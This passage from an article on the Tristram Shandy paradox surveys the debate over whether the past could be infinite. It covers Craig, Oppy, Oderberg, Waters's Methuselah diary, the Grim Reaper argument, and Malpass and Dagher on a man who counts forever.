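| 3. Backward story with a finished book | From eternity | A record of past days | Yes | No |
| 4. Eells's story | From eternity | A record of future days | Yes | Yes, if he can record the future |
| 5. Small's planning story | From eternity | Plans for future days | Yes | Yes |

The second and third versions fail because of the last day alone, so their failure is not evidence about the infinite. Oppy first took the third to be Craig's story, but in his reply to Oderberg he decided that Craig's Shandy has always been writing up past days in order and will continue for ever. If that Shandy skips no days, his timetable fails because the gap between each day and his writing about it shrinks to nothing as we go back in time. Oppy believes that the planning story is logically possible, though he admits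 he has no argument that should persuade Craig or Oderberg. Oderberg objects that nothing explains why the planner finishes when he does.

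## Can the story be repaired to show that the past had a beginning?

### Why not yesterday?

Craig also asked why the Shandy of the infinite past had not finished earlier. If he has had enough time to finish by today, he had also had enough by yesterday, or by any earlier day, because infinitely many years had passed by then too. Craig concluded that we could never find Shandy writing, however far back we looked, although the story assumes that he has always been writing.

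A Shandy who records past days never finishes, so there is no need to explain why he did not finish yesterday. That question makes sense only for a task with a last step. Craig also asked why a man who has been counting down the negative numbers forever, and is just now reaching 0, did not finish yesterday. Morriston answers that Craig confuses counting infinitely many numbers with counting all of them. If the man counts one number a day, he had counted infinitely many by yesterday but had reached only −1.

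Craig replied that his critics cannot explain why the man finishes now rather than earlier. They say he finishes now because infinitely many years have passed, but in Craig's view this would explain equally well why he finished at any earlier time. Morriston answers that having had enough time shows only that the man could have finished, not that he would have. One man might finish yesterday, another today and a third tomorrow, all counting at the same rate through an infinite past. They do the same work at the same speed and finish on different days, which may seem absurd, but Morriston points out that every infinite collection has oddities of this kind. Craig's question was meant to trouble even people who accept infinite collections, and this oddity gives them no new reason to worry.

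### The planner's finishing date

Oderberg (2002), in *Traversal of the Infinite, the "Big Bang," and the Kalam Cosmological Argument*, turned Craig's question into a demand for an explanation. He applied it to the planning story, in which Shandy has always been planning future days and finishes as his last day ends. In lines that Oppy quotes, Oderberg conceded that this story is internally consistent. But he relied on a principle of sufficient reason, which says that every event has an adequate explanation, and he thought that nothing could explain why the planner finishes when he does and not earlier, when the past was already infinite.

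Suppose Shandy finishes his plan at midnight on 31 December 2001. In *The Tristram Shandy Paradox*, Oppy replied that the state of the plan at any earlier time determines this date. At the end of 2000, Shandy has planned every day up to 30 December 2001 and needs one more year to plan the 31st. Ten years before the end, he has ten days left to plan. Anyone who knew how far he had got, and that he would keep to his rate, could work out when he would finish.

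Oderberg called this a "pseudo-explanation". He thought it circular because we know the state of the plan only from knowing when Shandy finished. In *The Tristram Shandy Paradox: Reply to Oderberg*, Oppy answered that the date can be calculated in advance from the state of the plan. Oppy was right, because how we learn a fact differs from what explains it.

Oppy also made a slip when he said that Shandy could not have stopped earlier with every day up to then planned, because there was no earlier time by which he had planned them all. On Oppy's own timetable, Shandy had done so by every earlier time. At the end of 2000, Shandy has planned all the days he has lived and the next 364. He carries on because he still has a day ahead to plan, so an explanation of his finishing date has to mention which day will be his last.

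Nothing in the sequence of Shandy's work yet explains why he follows his timetable and not another. Imagine a second planner who has also been planning for ever at the same rate, but who finishes at the end of 2000. At any time until then, his plan has reached a day 364 days earlier than the first planner's. In both cases, each year's work carries on from the work of the year before.

Oppy suggested that Shandy had always intended to stop at the end of 2001. Nothing explains this intention, but Oppy argued that it is a state, so it does not violate Oderberg's principle, which is about events. Oderberg could extend the principle to cover states and whole timetables, but it would then be much more controversial. He would also no longer need Shandy, since he could just as well ask why a pendulum that has been swinging forever is now on the left and not on the right.

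Oppy had also argued in his first paper that a story that leaves out an explanation does not rule one out, so Oderberg would have to show that no fuller version of the story could contain one. For example, God might always have willed that Shandy finish on that date. Oderberg objected that he was defending an argument for God's existence and could not be expected to assume its conclusion. Oppy replied that some other powerful being would do. He added that Craig's argument could not be sound if God's existence were both necessary and sufficient for infinite collections to be able to form by successive addition. Its premise that no such collection can form would then be false whenever its conclusion was true.

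Oppy's reply, *From the Tristram Shandy Paradox to the Christmas Shandy Paradox* (2003), ends by introducing a younger brother, Christmas Shandy, who has also been writing for ever but spends each year recording only the previous year's Christmas Day. As with the sparse record described earlier, he never has to write about the future, and he has no finishing date to explain. Oppy challenged his opponents to find an inconsistency or absurdity in this story. The story does not prove that an infinite past is possible, because someone who rejects an infinite past will also reject the story.

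### Methuselah's diary

Ben Waters, another defender of a finite past, saw a gap in Craig's argument. Even if Shandy could not have kept to his schedule for ever, Craig still had to show that he could have done so if the past were infinite. Waters's 2013 article *Methuselah's Diary and the Finitude of the Past* tries to fill the gap with a diarist whose instructions look easy to follow however long the past has been. A mathematician who blogs as Reasonably Faithless quotes the argument at length and criticises it in *Methuselah's Diary*, on Skeptic Ink.

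Waters's Methuselah has been alive on every past day that is a finite number of days ago. He writes only in the evening, completes half an entry each time, and remembers perfectly what he did the day before. Every evening he follows this rule:

- If he remembers working the evening before on an entry about that day or an earlier one, he continues from where he stopped. He finishes the entry if it is half done, and otherwise starts on the following day's entry.
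- If he does not remember doing so, he starts an entry about today.

Let f(d) be the day he writes about on the evening of day d. Waters's argument uses two conditions:

- f(d) ≤ d, which means that he never writes about a day still to come.
- f(d+2) = f(d) + 1, which means that two evenings later he is writing about the next day.

The first premise is that if some function meets both conditions on all the finitely distant past days, the past is finite. The second is that such a function exists, and Waters offers Methuselah's diary as an example. It follows that the past is finite.

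The first premise is true for the same reason that Shandy's schedule cannot reach back forever. For every two evenings we go back, the day Methuselah describes moves back by only one, so if we go back far enough, he would have been writing about the future, which breaks the first condition. So there must be a first finitely distant day. No day can come before it, because the day immediately before it would also be finitely distant.

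Reasonably Faithless accepts this proof but argues that Waters's support for the second premise is circular. If there was a first evening, the rule works. Methuselah remembers no earlier entry that evening, so he starts one about day 1. He finishes it on the second evening, spends the third and fourth on day 2, and so on. If there was no first evening, the second part of the rule never applies, because on every evening he remembers working on an entry the evening before. He must then always have been continuing earlier work, which the proof of the first premise shows is impossible. The diary is therefore a consistent example only if the past is finite, which is what Waters wanted to prove.

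Letting Methuselah write about future days would avoid the contradiction, but the diary would then no longer guarantee the first condition.

The blogger also shows that Waters's second premise is equivalent to his conclusion. By the first premise, the past is finite if a suitable function exists, and the diary with a first evening shows that one exists if the past is finite. The equivalence is not in itself a fault, because someone could have independent grounds for the second premise. Waters has something like this in mind, namely that it is hard to see what would stop a man with a pen and a good memory from following such a simple rule every evening.

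### The premise such arguments need

Craig and Waters both need the premise that if the past were infinite, the story would be possible. Morriston doubts that this is true of Shandy's story. He suggests replacing the premise with a weaker one, that if the past were infinite and Shandy could write about future days, he could always have been writing. Someone who is sure that nobody can record the future can accept this weaker premise and still believe that the past is infinite.

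A principle about recombining possible situations might supply the missing premise. The philosopher Robert Koons used one in 2014 in an argument based on a puzzle by José Benardete. A man is alive at 10:00. Infinitely many Grim Reapers are due to visit him after that, say at 11:00, 10:30, 10:15 and so on, so that none is first. Each kills him if he is still alive and otherwise does nothing. The man cannot live past any of these times, yet no Reaper can kill him, because an earlier one should already have done it.

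Everyone agrees that this story is impossible. Oppy (2025), in *Jeepers Reapers!*, explains how Koons used this impossibility to argue that no finite period can contain infinitely many successive intervals with no first. Koons assumed that a single Reaper is possible, with powers that don't depend on what happens elsewhere. He also assumed that if each region in a series is possible, and a spacetime could have room for them all, then a world could contain an exact copy of each. Given these assumptions, if a finite period could contain such a series of intervals, a world could contain a Reaper in each one, which is impossible.

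We could try the same method on Shandy. A year in which he writes an entry about a past day is certainly possible. If the past could be infinite, the principle would let us fill it with copies of that year. But each copy preserves only what happens within the year, including the words on Shandy's page. Whether those words describe a day that has already happened depends on the other years. On the timetable worked out earlier, entries from long enough ago are about days still to come. Recombination could therefore give us a man who has always been writing, but it does not guarantee that he has been recording his past.

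Methuselah looks like a better candidate, because his habit of following the rule does belong to him on each evening. Oppy's answer to Koons applies here. His example has two light bulbs, the first built to be on exactly when the second is off, and the second built to be on exactly when the first is on. Each bulb is possible, but if they are connected, they can't both work as designed, because whether the second is on or off, the first must be both on and off. The example involves nothing infinite. Oppy concludes that we can recombine independent regions freely, but that when what happens in one region depends on another, the things in them must be able to carry out their dispositions together. Methuselah's evenings depend on each other, and if there was no first evening, he can't have followed his rule on all of them.

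Alexander Pruss, who uses the Reapers to argue for causal finitism, finds this sort of restriction implausible. He imagines a version in which the Reapers turn on a lamp instead of killing a man, and each has a dial that sets its time. Someone could set the dials so that the times run in the opposite order and there is a first Reaper, or could add another Reaper at 9:59. Pruss thinks it strange that these arrangements should be possible and the original impossible, since physical things can generally be moved and adjusted.

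Oppy replies that if causal finitism is false, the instruction to turn on the lamp if it is off does not fully specify what a Reaper does, because it leaves out the case in which there is no first Reaper. In that case the Reapers might all do something else, such as flicker. The flickering seems contrived, but Oppy's main point does not need it. The two bulbs show that things that are possible separately can be impossible together, without any mysterious force preventing the combination. Oppy argues only that the Reapers do not settle whether the past is finite, and he takes no position on that question himself.

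### A man who never stops counting

Craig's more general claim was that no actual infinite can form by successive addition. Viglione limits it to additions that each take the same amount of time. Without that limit, Achilles would be an obvious objection, as would the Shandy who writes his whole autobiography in an hour.

Russell's forward story may be a counterexample even with this limit. Shandy adds one entry every year, so in an endless life he writes infinitely many. In discussing this story, Oderberg at one point assumed that the future is an actual infinite. He also held that every series of events in time forms by successive addition. Oppy pointed out that if both are true, an actual infinite can form by successive addition. A defender of the general claim must therefore deny that an endless future is an actual infinite. Oppy accepts the forward story as a counterexample because he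 thinks future events are as real as past ones. Oderberg does not, because he thinks the future is only potentially infinite.

Fred Dretske had used a simpler example in 1965. A man called George starts counting and never stops. For any whole number we choose, George will count it, just as Russell's Shandy will write up any day. Malpass (2021), in *All the time in the world*, set out the argument as follows:

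1. George could start counting now and never stop.
2. If he does, he will count each whole number.
3. If he will count each whole number, he will count infinitely many numbers.
4. So it is possible that he will count infinitely many numbers.

Craig objected that George can never reach infinity, because he would first have to count the number just before it, and there isn't one. Malpass agreed, but replied that the argument is about how many numbers George will count and does not require one of them to be infinity.

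A more serious objection is that George's count is only potentially infinite: it keeps growing but is always finite. *Physicists Philosophers Reply to the Kalam Cosmological Argument Pt II*, a response on Craig's website Reasonable Faith, argues that George will count any given finite number, but that adding finite quantities can't turn a potential infinite into an actual one. Malpass answers by distinguishing what George "will have counted" from what he "will count". At one number a second, George will have counted ten numbers after ten seconds and a million after a million seconds. The collection of numbers he will have counted by a given time is always finite and keeps growing, but the collection of numbers he will count is infinite from the start and doesn't grow.

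Malpass rejects a possible objection that if George will count every number, there must come a time when he will have counted every number. Malpass argues that this inference can fail even in a finite future. Suppose that time has a last moment, and that something is true only then. Beforehand, we can say that it will be true, but not that it will have been true, because no time comes after the last moment. Likewise, no time comes after all of George's counting.

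Craig's defenders could also say that past events have accumulated in a way that future events have not. If we keep dropping marbles into a jar one at a time, the jar never contains infinitely many. Malpass argues that on Craig's own view of time, only the present exists, so past events don't accumulate either. He compares them to marbles dropped into a jar with a hole in the bottom. If past, present and future events all exist equally, the jar always contains every marble. The accumulation argument works best on the "growing block" view, which says that the past and present exist but the future does not. Malpass admits that this view seems to rescue Craig's premise, but he doubts that every version of it does.

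Dagher (2022), in *Properties, Collections, and the Successive Addition Argument*, replied that Malpass had proved something about each number but nothing about the collection. George will count each of infinitely many numbers. But on Dagher's reading, a collection has formed by successive addition only if there is a time by which every member has been added, and for George there is no such time. Dagher pointed out that Malpass's steps would work equally well in the future perfect. George will have counted each number, so by the same reasoning he will have counted infinitely many, which Malpass himself denies.

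Dagher is right that both sentences are ambiguous. "George will count infinitely many numbers" is true if it means that there are infinitely many numbers he will get to, and false if it means that at some time he will have got to infinitely many. George is therefore not a counterexample on Dagher's reading of "formed", but this gives us no reason to believe Craig's premise. George never completes an infinite collection because he always has more numbers ahead of him. If the past had no beginning, every past day has already been added, and George's failure does not show that this is impossible.

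In *Two New Successive Addition Arguments*, Dagher later argued that a weaker premise than Craig's would support the same conclusion. Link (2025), in *Successive Addition Argument*, defends George against Dagher's later objection and wants to remove the idea of completeness from the debate. George could then count as a counterexample, but Craig could reply that his objection had always been to completing an infinite series.

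### A beginning infinitely long ago

Craig and his critics mostly agreed that nobody who starts somewhere can complete an infinite series of equal steps. Viglione denies even this. He puts the whole numbers, positive and negative, in an unusual order:

0, 1, 2, 3, … …, −3, −2, −1

The list has a first and a last member, with infinitely many between them. Every number except 0 has another immediately before it, so Viglione sees no contradiction in someone counting the numbers one at a time in this order. The total never changes from finite to infinite at a particular step, but that is also true of a count without a beginning.

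After critics had answered his first argument, Craig tried another. He argued that if Shandy had always been writing, Shandy would now be infinitely far behind and so would have to be writing about a day infinitely long ago, which Craig thought absurd. Oderberg likewise held that there is no day such a Shandy could be writing about. Viglione replies that there would be such a day in the remote stretch of days described earlier, although a Shandy who had always been writing would need an endless series of such stretches.

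Craig could insist that any two days must be a finite time apart. Viglione would answer that the structure of time is an empirical question, and that he needs only the possibility of a past in which some days are infinitely far apart. Even if Craig were right, he would not have shown that the past is finite, because he would still need the premise that an infinite past would have made Shandy's schedule possible.
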